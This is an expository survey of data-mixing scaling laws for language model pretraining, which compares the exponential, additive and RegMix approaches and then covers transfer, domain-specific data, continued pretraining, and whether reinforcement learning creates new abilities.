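Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two sources, GitHub code and web text. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on mixtures with 25 to 75 percent code. Once they had subtracted a constant from the loss on a source, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that source's share rose. For $M$ sources, they extended this to

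$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on source $i$ and $r_j$ is the share of source $j$. The constant $c_i$ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove. If $t_{ij}$ is negative, training on source $j$ lowers the loss on source $i$, and if it is positive, training on $j$ raises it. In a fit to five broad kinds of text, most kinds had little effect on each other. Dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics made models worse at prose.

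Most scaling laws use powers instead of exponentials, but a negative power of $r_i$ becomes infinite when the share is zero. A real model's loss stays finite, because a model that has never trained on code can still predict some of it from what it learned elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested the exponential law on code, web text and books by fitting it to 24 mixtures and predicting eight others. The average error was about 0.04 for code and below 0.01 for web text and books.

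The exponential law applies to only one model size and one length of training. To predict losses at a larger scale, Ye and colleagues use ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate each mixture's proxy losses, first to longer training and then to larger models. They then fit the exponential law to the extrapolated losses, so any error in the extrapolations carries over into the fit. Even so, in their main test, a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of the chosen mixture did about as well as one trained for 48 percent more steps on the default mixture.

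### Why the best mixture depends on the target

The following example is invented. Suppose a corpus contains only code and ordinary text, $r$ is the share of code, and proxy runs give these two fitted laws:

$$L_{\text{code}} = 0.9 + 0.8e^{-4r}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = 1.0 + 0.5e^{-3(1-r)}.$$

More code lowers the code loss and raises the text loss. If the developer cares equally about both, the best share of code, $r$, is where adding a little more code would lower the code loss as much as it raised the text loss. This happens when $3.2e^{-4r} = 1.5e^{-3(1-r)}$, which gives $r$ of about 0.54. If code counts for 20 percent of the target and text for 80, the same calculation gives about 0.34.

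| Share of code in training | Code loss | Text loss | Average, equal weights | Average, 20% code and 80% text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 0.34 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

The best mixture depends on what the model is for. The best share of code in the training data also differs from code's weight in the target. A developer who gives code a weight of 20 percent gets a slightly better result by training on 34 percent code than on 20 percent, because the first portions of code lower the code loss a great deal and raise the text loss only a little.

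### Additive and joint laws

In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) put the mixture, the model size $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ into a single formula. Their additive law extends the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_j r_j^{\gamma_j}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The constants $C_j$ and $\gamma_j$ describe how much each source helps with the target. Only the second term depends on the mixture. Making the model larger lowers the loss by the same amount for every mixture, so under the additive law the best mixture is the same at every scale.

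The joint law drops that assumption by letting $A$ and $B$ depend on the shares:

$$A = \left(\sum_j C^{A}_j r_j\right)^{\gamma^{A}}, \qquad B = \left(\sum_j C^{B}_j r_j\right)^{\gamma^{B}}.$$

In the invented example, suppose a larger model halves the part of the text loss that depends on the mixture, from $0.5e^{-3(1-r)}$ to $0.25e^{-3(1-r)}$, and leaves the code loss unchanged. Reducing the share of text then raises the text loss by less, so the best share of code under equal weights rises from 0.54 to 0.64.

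Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven sources, and used the laws to predict the losses of 3-billion-parameter models on new mixtures. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31 percent on the web corpus C4 to 4.45 percent on Wikipedia. The joint law was more accurate on Wikipedia and scientific papers but less accurate on the other five sources. About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws when the data had four sources, and about 20 were enough when it had six or eight.

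Even errors this small can matter. One percent of a loss of 3 is 0.03, which is about how much the Chinchilla law predicts the loss would fall if a training set of a trillion tokens were doubled. An error that is the same for every mixture doesn't affect their ranking, but one that varies between mixtures can easily change which ranks first.

They also trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The model trained on the additive law's best mixture for OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text used in post-training, scored 37 percent on MMLU. The model trained on the best mixture for the average of the seven sources scored 32 percent, the one trained on equal shares scored 30 percent, and the one trained on the corpus's default mixture scored 25 percent, the same as random guessing. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA differed by at most two points. The law recommended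 no Wikipedia for OpenHermes, but the researchers included 1 percent. The mixture for the seven-source average contained 17 percent Wikipedia.

### RegMix and rank invariance

To choose a data mixture for a large model, a developer only needs to know which mixture has the lowest loss, not what that loss will be. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that mixtures keep the same order across model sizes and lengths of training, a property it calls rank invariance. If this holds, the proxy models can be tiny.

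"RegMix: Data Mixture as Regression for Language Model Pre-training" reports training 512 models, each with a million parameters, on a billion tokens each, drawn from 17 sources in very different proportions. Together, the 512 runs took about 2 percent of the computation needed to train a single billion-parameter model. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict a model's loss on a web corpus from each source's share of its training data. They tried a linear version and one that used decision trees, which can capture interactions between sources. The regression can score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds, and the researchers averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss to get the final mixture.

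To test rank invariance, they trained 64 models with a billion parameters each on new mixtures. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.97 for the decision trees and 0.88 for the linear version, where 1 is a perfect match. The chosen mixture also beat all 64 candidates. With a fixed budget for proxy runs, testing more mixtures improved predictions more than running each one longer. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 on 0.8 billion each.

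This is impressive for models a thousand times smaller than the target model, but the test was fairly easy. The mixtures ranged from almost none of a source to almost all of it, and performance was measured by loss on web text. A model trained on hardly any web text will do badly on that measure at any size. Developers usually choose among sensible mixtures that are much more alike, and a high correlation across a wide range of mixtures is weak evidence that small models can rank similar ones correctly.

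### Comparing the laws

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) reused the 64 models of one billion parameters each to compare these formulas on the same data. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the others on all 17 sources. They also tested two versions of their own law and BiMix, an earlier law in which the loss on a source depends only on that source's share and the amount of training.

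| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | Constants to fit for 17 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 0.136 | 289 |
| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 | 34 |
| Additive | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
| New law, capacity only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| New law, capacity and noise | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |

The new law has the lowest relative and absolute error, and it uses far fewer constants than the additive law. With 595 constants and only 1,088 losses to fit (64 models on 17 sources), the additive law could easily fit noise. The ranking of the older laws is less certain. The exponential law is the worst of them by relative error but nearly as good as the additive law by absolute error. In Shukor and colleagues' own comparison, which used only four sources, its error was never above 0.44 percent.

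RegMix is also at a disadvantage here because it is designed to rank mixtures, and a method can rank them well while predicting their losses inaccurately. Dai and Zheng describe their version of RegMix as decision trees in one place and as a linear formula in another, so the RegMix row warrants some caution.

A better way to test a law is to train a model on the mixture it predicts will be best. Dai and Zheng did this for their own law and competing laws in four experiments, with models of 122 million to a billion parameters. Their law's mixture produced the model with the lowest loss each time.

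### Why mixtures behave this way

Dai and Zheng derive their law from an assumption about what sources have in common. All sources need the same basic skills, such as grammar, and each also has a long list of specialised skills of its own, from common to rare. A model has room for only so many skills. It learns the basic ones and then divides its remaining capacity among the specialised lists, going further down the list of a source with a larger share. For $D$ training tokens, the loss on source $i$ is approximately

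$$L_i = c_i x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D r_i)^{-a_i} + E_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is how far down the list for source $i$ the model gets. It depends on every source's share, because the sources compete for capacity, as biographies and web text did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The second term is noise, since a model with room for a skill still learns it imperfectly from a few examples. The model gets $D r_i$ tokens from source $i$.

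Shukor and colleagues found that, under their fitted laws, the best training mixture never matched the target's proportions exactly unless the target was a single source. If capacity were the only factor, an exact match would be best, because the model would then divide its capacity just as the target requires. The noise term accounts for the difference. Some sources need more examples before a model learns their skills properly, so the best mixture gives them more than their weight in the target.

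This explanation is good but simplified. The derivation is for linear regression, a far simpler model than a Transformer, and it assumes that each specialised skill belongs to only one source. In simulations, the law still fitted well when up to 40 percent of the specialised skills were shared. The noise term becomes infinite when a source's share is zero, which is the flaw that led Ye and colleagues to avoid power laws. Dai and Zheng left those observations out of the fit, so their law can't usefully predict what a model can do on a source it never trained on.

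In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask when a second data source does more than supply extra examples. They study regression with a target source and an auxiliary source that follow the same underlying rule but differ in which patterns are common. For some combinations, the loss falls as a steeper power of the amount of data when training on both sources than when training on either alone. This depends on how quickly pattern frequency falls off in each source and how fast the two datasets grow relative to each other. Their experiments with small language models showed the same kind of speed-up.

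Proxy runs can lead to the wrong choice of mixture when the power differs between mixtures. In another invented case, the removable part of the loss is $D^{-0.20}$ for one mixture and $1.2D^{-0.25}$ for another, with $D$ in billions of tokens. The first mixture is better up to about 38 billion tokens, and the second is better beyond that. Choosing by proxy runs on a billion tokens would favor the first mixture, which would be the wrong choice for any large model.

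### Does the ranking survive scaling?

Magnusson and colleagues ran the broadest test of rankings. They trained models on 25 corpora and ranked the corpora by the benchmark scores of the models with 150 million parameters. This ranking correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at a billion parameters in about 80 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so the ranking was wrong for roughly 60 of them.

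This result is much weaker than RegMix's correlation of 0.97, but the two are compatible. Magnusson and colleagues predicted benchmark scores, which are noisier than loss, and compared real corpora instead of extreme mixtures. Some of the errors probably involve pairs of corpora that perform so similarly that a different random seed could reverse their order, and choosing the wrong one in those cases makes little difference.

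Other experiments show that the best mixture changes with model size. Dai and Zheng fitted their law to 200-million-parameter models and used it to calculate separate mixtures for that size and for 700 million parameters. When they trained 700-million-parameter models, the mixture calculated for that size gave the lower loss. In a similar test, a law fitted only to 122-million-parameter models produced a mixture for a billion-parameter model that matched the one from the additive law, which had been fitted to much larger runs.

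The largest test is by Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. They studied mixtures for midtraining, using models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. They fitted their law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active, and tested it on one with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion were active. Their law is

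$$L = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{s_i^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}},$$

where $M$ is model size and $s_i$ is the share of some underlying kind of content, which may be spread over several datasets. Size and share multiply each other and $\beta_i$ differs between kinds of content, so the best mixture changes as the model grows. In their fits, larger models needed a larger share of knowledge-rich text and smaller shares of mathematics and code. This agrees with Roberts and colleagues' finding that knowledge needs parameters while code needs data.

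The table gives the weighted average score of the 55-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, for mixtures chosen in different ways.

| How the mixture was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| By hand, after trying many recipes on the full-size model | 49.6% |
| On small models, then used unchanged | 51.4% |
| Exponential law | 51.9% |
| Additive or joint law, whichever fitted better | 52.6% |
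| Li, Gu and Zhang's law | 53.2% |

Using the mixture that worked best for small models gained 1.8 points over human judgement, and accounting for model size gained up to 1.8 more. The differences between the last three rows are small and could be due to chance. The new law also benefited from better-chosen proxy runs, which were concentrated at the smallest and largest model sizes, while the other laws used the same number of runs at every size.

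Rank invariance is therefore a useful approximation that gets worse as the gap in scale widens and as the candidates get closer together. Small runs can reliably eliminate poor mixtures but are much less reliable for choosing between good ones. Wu and colleagues also cite work in which small changes to the training settings altered which mixture looked best. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for choosing mixtures perform inconsistently. They traced this to inaccurate values for the constants in the mixing law that each method implicitly assumes, and proposed estimating those constants repeatedly during the main training run.

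### From loss to benchmark scores

All these laws forecast loss most directly, and converting loss into a benchmark score adds another source of error. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on such forecasts and found that scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

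Scores do not always follow a trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which models suddenly improve at some scale, tasks on which larger models do worse, and tasks on which scores fall and then rise. It also reports that choosing the measure carefully reduces these irregularities but does not remove them.

Loss on general text is also a poor basis for comparing mixtures, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues' loss-to-loss curves shift when the corpus changes. Li, Gu and Zhang deal with this by predicting each benchmark from losses on many validation sets at once. Accuracy on a benchmark is

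$$\text{accuracy} = C + \frac{A}{1 + \exp(k_1L_1 + \dots + k_nL_n + B)},$$

an S-shaped curve that is flat when the model is guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near its best score. The curve fitted 14 benchmarks well, but needed losses on over 200 validation sets to do so. Those losses are cheap to collect, since one training run produces many checkpoints.

Magnusson and colleagues found that using small models to predict the best corpus takes much less compute for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, and that the best corpus for SIQA, the test of social reasoning, is hard to predict at every scale they tried. This may be because the choice of data hardly affects SIQA scores, so even a small amount of noise can change how the candidates rank. Across Liu and colleagues' 64 mixtures, the best and worst SIQA scores differed by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.4 for HellaSwag.

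### Abilities that no proxy run shows

Abilities that every proxy model lacks are the hardest to forecast. If all the proxy models score at chance, a formula fitted to their scores will predict chance performance at every scale.

A proxy model that fails a whole task can sometimes still provide evidence about a larger model if researchers measure its accuracy on each step. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task 0.1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 90 percent of the time. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, even if accuracy on single steps had improved steadily from the start.

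This works only if the small models have begun to learn the parts. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model below the critical size or mixing ratio learned almost none of the facts, so a finer measure would have detected little progress. Their formula for the threshold gives another way to make a forecast. A developer can find the lowest frequency at which proxy models of several sizes learn facts, then extrapolate to estimate which rarer facts a larger model will learn. But the proxy models must have learned some facts of the same kind, and the developer must know how often the rarer ones appear.

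None of the mixing laws covers a new kind of ability when no one knows which measurements on small models would reveal it. A law can predict a much larger model's loss on mathematical text to within a few percent without predicting whether that model can prove a theorem that every smaller model failed to prove.

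## Domain-specific data, and how far learning carries over from other data

Mixing laws include fitted constants for how much each source helps with a target, but they don't explain why one source helps more than another. Much of the difference comes from specificity, or how close the training data is to the task. For predicting which hospital patients will return within a month, old discharge notes are highly specific, medical textbooks are less specific, and novels are hardly specific at all.

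Specificity differs from quality as filters measure it. A filter built to find encyclopedia-like text would probably reject discharge notes because they are full of abbreviations and broken sentences. Specificity also differs from rarity, which depends on how often something appears in the data. In the invented corpus of medical articles, a single recorded exchange between two pharmacists about the drug interaction would be rare but very close to the task of answering pharmacists' questions.

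### Selecting text by its closeness to a task

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chose pretraining text purely by its similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers converted the practice questions from ten benchmarks and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, then ranked the documents by similarity to each question. They scored each document based on its best rank for any question. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the scores, ran it over a pool of 24 trillion tokens, and kept the top 10 percent.

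They also repeated the selection with one benchmark at a time. The table shows percent accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| Benchmark used to select the text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 15.6 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 17.3 |
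| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 59.9 | 81.3 | 40.4 |

Each model did best on the benchmark used to select its training text. The model trained on text resembling PIQA's questions about physical common sense scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing on MMLU. The gains on matching benchmarks don't seem to come from leaked answers, because removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

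Models trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks reached the same average score as models trained on text from strong existing filters, with 1.8 to 2.8 times less computation. But in longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, the model scored 44.2 percent on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3 percent for a model trained on text from the DCLM-Baseline filter. When the researchers selected text for those 39 benchmarks instead, the model scored 46.4 percent on them and still slightly beat the DCLM-Baseline model on the original ten. So text that is close to many different tasks makes a good general corpus.

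It can be hard to tell from looking at training data how close it is to a task. Selecting web pages that resembled GitHub lowered the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.0 to 52.3 percent, while selecting pages that resembled a set of mathematics exercises raised it to 60.4 percent, even though none of the ten is mainly a mathematics test. The exercises are short questions with answers, so their form may have mattered more than their subject.

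### Effective data transferred

Transfer is improvement on one kind of data that comes from training on another. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's loss on unfamiliar kinds of text exceeded its loss on familiar text by a roughly constant amount as the model improved. That gap doesn't show how much training data would make up for it.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained some models on Python code alone. They trained others on English text first and then fine-tuned them on Python, meaning that they continued training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Suppose a fine-tuned model reaches a certain loss after $D_F$ characters of Python, and a model of the same size trained only on Python needs $D_E$ characters to reach it. The effective data transferred is

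$$D_T = D_E - D_F,$$

the amount of Python that the English text replaced. When Python was scarce, their measurements fitted

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. They fitted the constants for two kinds of pretraining data:

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

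For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters}.$$

This is about 475 times as much Python as the model was fine-tuned on. Hernandez and colleagues plotted a measured value of about 1,000 times for the same case, so the fitted law can be off by a factor of two at a single point. With the constants for the mix of text and code, the result is about 545 million characters.

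The multiplier shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. With 3 million characters of Python, text pretraining is worth about 72 times the fine-tuning data, down from 475. For transfer from text, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python. Models trained only on a small Python dataset stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models continued to improve.

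English web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent transfer could have come from training on that Python. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3 percent of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed that much extra Python into the text. If the Python already there explained the whole effect, the effective data should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

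The law holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what the model would need to come within 1 percent of its best possible loss. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining made the smallest models worse, and some never caught up with models trained on Python alone. They call this ossification and suggest that better training settings might prevent it. They tested only one architecture and used only Python as the target.

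They also propose $\alpha$ as a measure of distance, with smaller values for more closely related kinds of data. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same kind of law to models of heart recordings, but the researchers take a smaller exponent as a sign of limited transfer. Their exponent was much smaller, at 0.42, for a dataset further from the pretraining data. Neither interpretation can hold in general, because the exponent describes only how quickly transferred data grows as fine-tuning data is added. The amount of transferred data also depends on the constant $k$, which was eleven times larger for the mix with code. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing $D_T$ itself at the model size and amount of data they have.

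Transfer may also be uneven, with training on one kind of data helping with a second more than the second helps with the first. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimated these effects between six kinds of medical scan and used them to divide a training budget. At a medium-sized budget, the resulting loss was 0.0451, compared with 0.0671 for equal shares. The same method gave a loss of 0.0799, worse than equal shares, when it assumed no transfer between kinds of scan. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning on several subjects at once, adding the effective data transferred from the other subjects to each subject's own examples.

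### Transfer from very distant data

Some researchers have tried pre-pretraining, in which a model learns to predict artificial sequences with no natural language in them before it trains on ordinary text. These sequences can be strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close. The researchers hope the model learns to keep track of nested structure, which sentences also have. One early result suggested that pre-pretraining could reduce the ordinary text needed to reach a given loss by 33 percent, but it came from a single run.

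*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages. For the smallest models, it tested eight combinations of artificial language and tokenizer per natural language, with three runs each. Of the 48 combinations, 20 helped in all three runs and 6 hurt in all three. The other 22 helped in some runs and hurt in others, although only the random seed differed between runs. Seven of the 20 consistent gains were in English, so the earlier studies, which used only English, happened to test a favourable case.

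In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) compared pre-pretraining on artificial data with spending the same computation on ordinary text. Pre-pretraining never gave a lower loss, even when the only alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens of text. They also reproduced an earlier 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity, but it disappeared when they changed the models' random starting values. Artificial data helped when added on top of a very small budget of text, but that benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Transfer from data this different from ordinary text is therefore small and unreliable, although other synthetic data could do better.

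### When a little targeted data beats scale

At the opposite extreme, developers can write training examples for one exact task. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) did this for BLiMP, a grammar benchmark with 67 tests. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

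In one study, researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated for 20 epochs, and picked the nine tests on which it did worse than guessing. For each test, they replaced 1 percent of the text with synthetic documents that included the relevant construction and trained a new model. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine. The gap with a big model was largest on a test of sentences such as "It's himself that Robert admired", where the ungrammatical version is "It's himself that admired Robert".

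| Model and training data | Accuracy on this test |
|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, web text only | 37.2% |
| With 1% unrelated synthetic text | 44.7% |
| With 0.01% targeted text, about 30 example sentences | 72.3% |
| With 1% targeted text, about 3,000 example sentences | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, over 15 trillion tokens | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | 49.6% |

The small model beat a model with over 500 times as many parameters and 150,000 times as much unique training text. Thirty sentences produced most of the gain, so the web-only model could probably have learned the construction, but its training data had too few clear examples.

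However, the test is extremely narrow. It is one of 67, and Renduchintala and Bhatia generated the added sentences from a template for that very test. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote the documents, so the small model depended indirectly on a large one. Across all 67 tests, the 70B Llama averaged 84.2 percent, and the small model trained only on web text averaged 74.8 percent. The additions changed the small model's average little. On another of the nine tests, the targeted model scored 51.8 percent, still below the 70B Llama's 57.6 percent. On a third, targeted examples didn't help at all. The experiment shows that a missing kind of example can cause a failure that more web text does not fix, but not that targeted data can replace scale over a whole subject.

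### Specialised models against general ones

In 2023, *BloombergGPT*, by Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, described a model Bloomberg had built for finance, with 50 billion parameters and a training corpus of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general model, about two weeks before the paper appeared. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On ConvFinQA, a set of conversational questions about figures in company reports, BloombergGPT had scored 43 percent, while GPT-4 scored 76 percent without seeing any worked examples. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much financial text it was trained on or why it did better than the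 specialised model.

A recent comparison in medicine had a similar result. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against leading general models. A 2026 version in *Nature Medicine* repeated the test with newer models, which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. Gemini answered 97.4 percent of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6 percent for OpenEvidence and 88.4 percent for UpToDate. On realistic health conversations, the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0 percent, and the clinical tools scored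 62.6 and 61.3 percent.

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the study's first version wrote that flaws in its design undermined its conclusions, but conceded that general models might well do better on standard benchmarks. Spichak (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, quotes UpToDate's objection that the sample was small and not reproducible. The main problem for the question of training data is that the study compares finished products, which differ in their underlying models and in everything built around them, so the scores can't show what medical training data contributed.

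Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from is more informative. *Medmarks* (2026) reports such comparisons for six recent medical models, and medical training improved results on most of the datasets. Baichuan-M2 beat its general counterpart, but that pair isn't a clean test because its developers had also trained it to reason at length before answering. Medical training usually improves a model, but a stronger general model can still beat the medically trained one.

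Specialised data helps most clearly where general models have little relevant text to learn from. Hospital records, for example, are private, and their mix of abbreviations, codes and templates is unlike most web text. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens of records from one hospital system and 627 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on five tasks, including predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

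Without fine-tuning, both the specialised and the general models did poorly on four of the five tasks, with scores from 36.6 to 71.7 percent, so specialised pretraining alone was not sufficient. After fine-tuning, the specialised model with 1 billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times larger by 3.64 to 6.75 percent. It also transferred to another health system, so what it had learned was not specific to one hospital. Because both kinds of model were fine-tuned, this result is much better evidence for the value of specialised pretraining than a comparison with a general model that had not been fine-tuned.

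Specialised training is therefore most promising when the data is private or scarce, its format is unusual, the task is narrow and the model has to be small. Small models have less room for text that doesn't help with the task. The experiments on matching pretraining data to benchmarks support this, since the best filter kept only the closest 3 percent of the text at $10^{20}$ operations and 30 percent at $10^{23}$. General models have the advantage when public text covers the subject well and the task requires many abilities at once, as licensing exams and open-ended conversations do. Their developers can also spend far more on computation, so a specialised model may beat the current general model but lose to its successor.

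### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model from scratch, so most adapt an existing one. Continued pretraining uses the same next-token prediction as the original pretraining, but on text from the new domain. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) gives the example of BioMistral, which was made by training the general model Mistral further on biomedical papers. It outperformed other open medical models.

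Starting from a general model doesn't always give the best result. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) describes three early biomedical models. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were built by further training a general model, while PubMedBERT was trained on biomedical text from the start. PubMedBERT did better on several benchmarks. A model trained from scratch can also have a tokenizer suited to medical words, which may explain part of the difference. These models were small by current standards, and Hernandez and colleagues' law suggests that larger models benefit more from earlier general training.

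Continued pretraining can also make a model forget. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss on the new text, but many of the same parameters also store what the model learned earlier. If the new text is all medical, the loss doesn't penalize a change that helps with medical text but damages the model's French. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some general text into the domain text so that such damage raises the loss. Another is to merge the adapted model with the original, for example by averaging their parameters. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites studies in which merging restored general abilities and kept the new knowledge. It also cites a study in which further training raised a model's perplexity on the domain it was meant to learn.

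A higher learning rate makes a model learn new data faster but also forget old data faster. By the end of pretraining the rate is very low, so a model trained further at that rate learns little. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues raised the learning rate, lowered it again during the new run, and replayed some of the old data. The resulting models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on the old and new data together, and took much less compute to train.

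A developer who controls the whole training run can also choose when the specialised data appears. Stern and colleagues found that models lost what they had learned from artificial data once training on ordinary text began. Mixing the same data in throughout the run prevented this, though it didn't significantly improve the models' handling of ordinary text. A model may therefore forget what it learns from specialised data that appears only at the start. Putting the data near the end leaves less time for forgetting, which is one reason to use midtraining.

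Late placement also concentrates the data. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of medical text for a training run of 100 billion tokens. The text makes up 1 percent of the data if it is spread evenly through the run, but 20 percent of the last 5 billion tokens if it is all placed there. Gu and colleagues found that models don't learn facts whose share of the data is below a threshold, so late placement might teach facts that even spreading would not. This is only an inference from their results. A short stage also gives the model less time to connect the new facts with the rest of what it has learned.

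### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model can learn only from attempts that it makes. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the probability of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly on each attempt, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing any correct answer to reward. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that answers correctly at least occasionally. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning then builds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

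Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct (pass@k). The models did better after reinforcement learning when allowed one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when allowed dozens or hundreds.

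Reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and training raises its success on A to 80 percent but lowers its success on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model is over 99 percent likely to solve each one, while the trained model will never solve B.

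Many attempts can also produce a correct answer by luck, especially when the answer is a single number. Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck doesn't explain the whole result. A second objection is that the training runs may have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest.

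Neither study controlled the pretraining data, so a rare skill could have been present undetected. Yuan, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by inventing functions that change strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer chains than any in its training. Ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before, although the separate skills came from earlier training.

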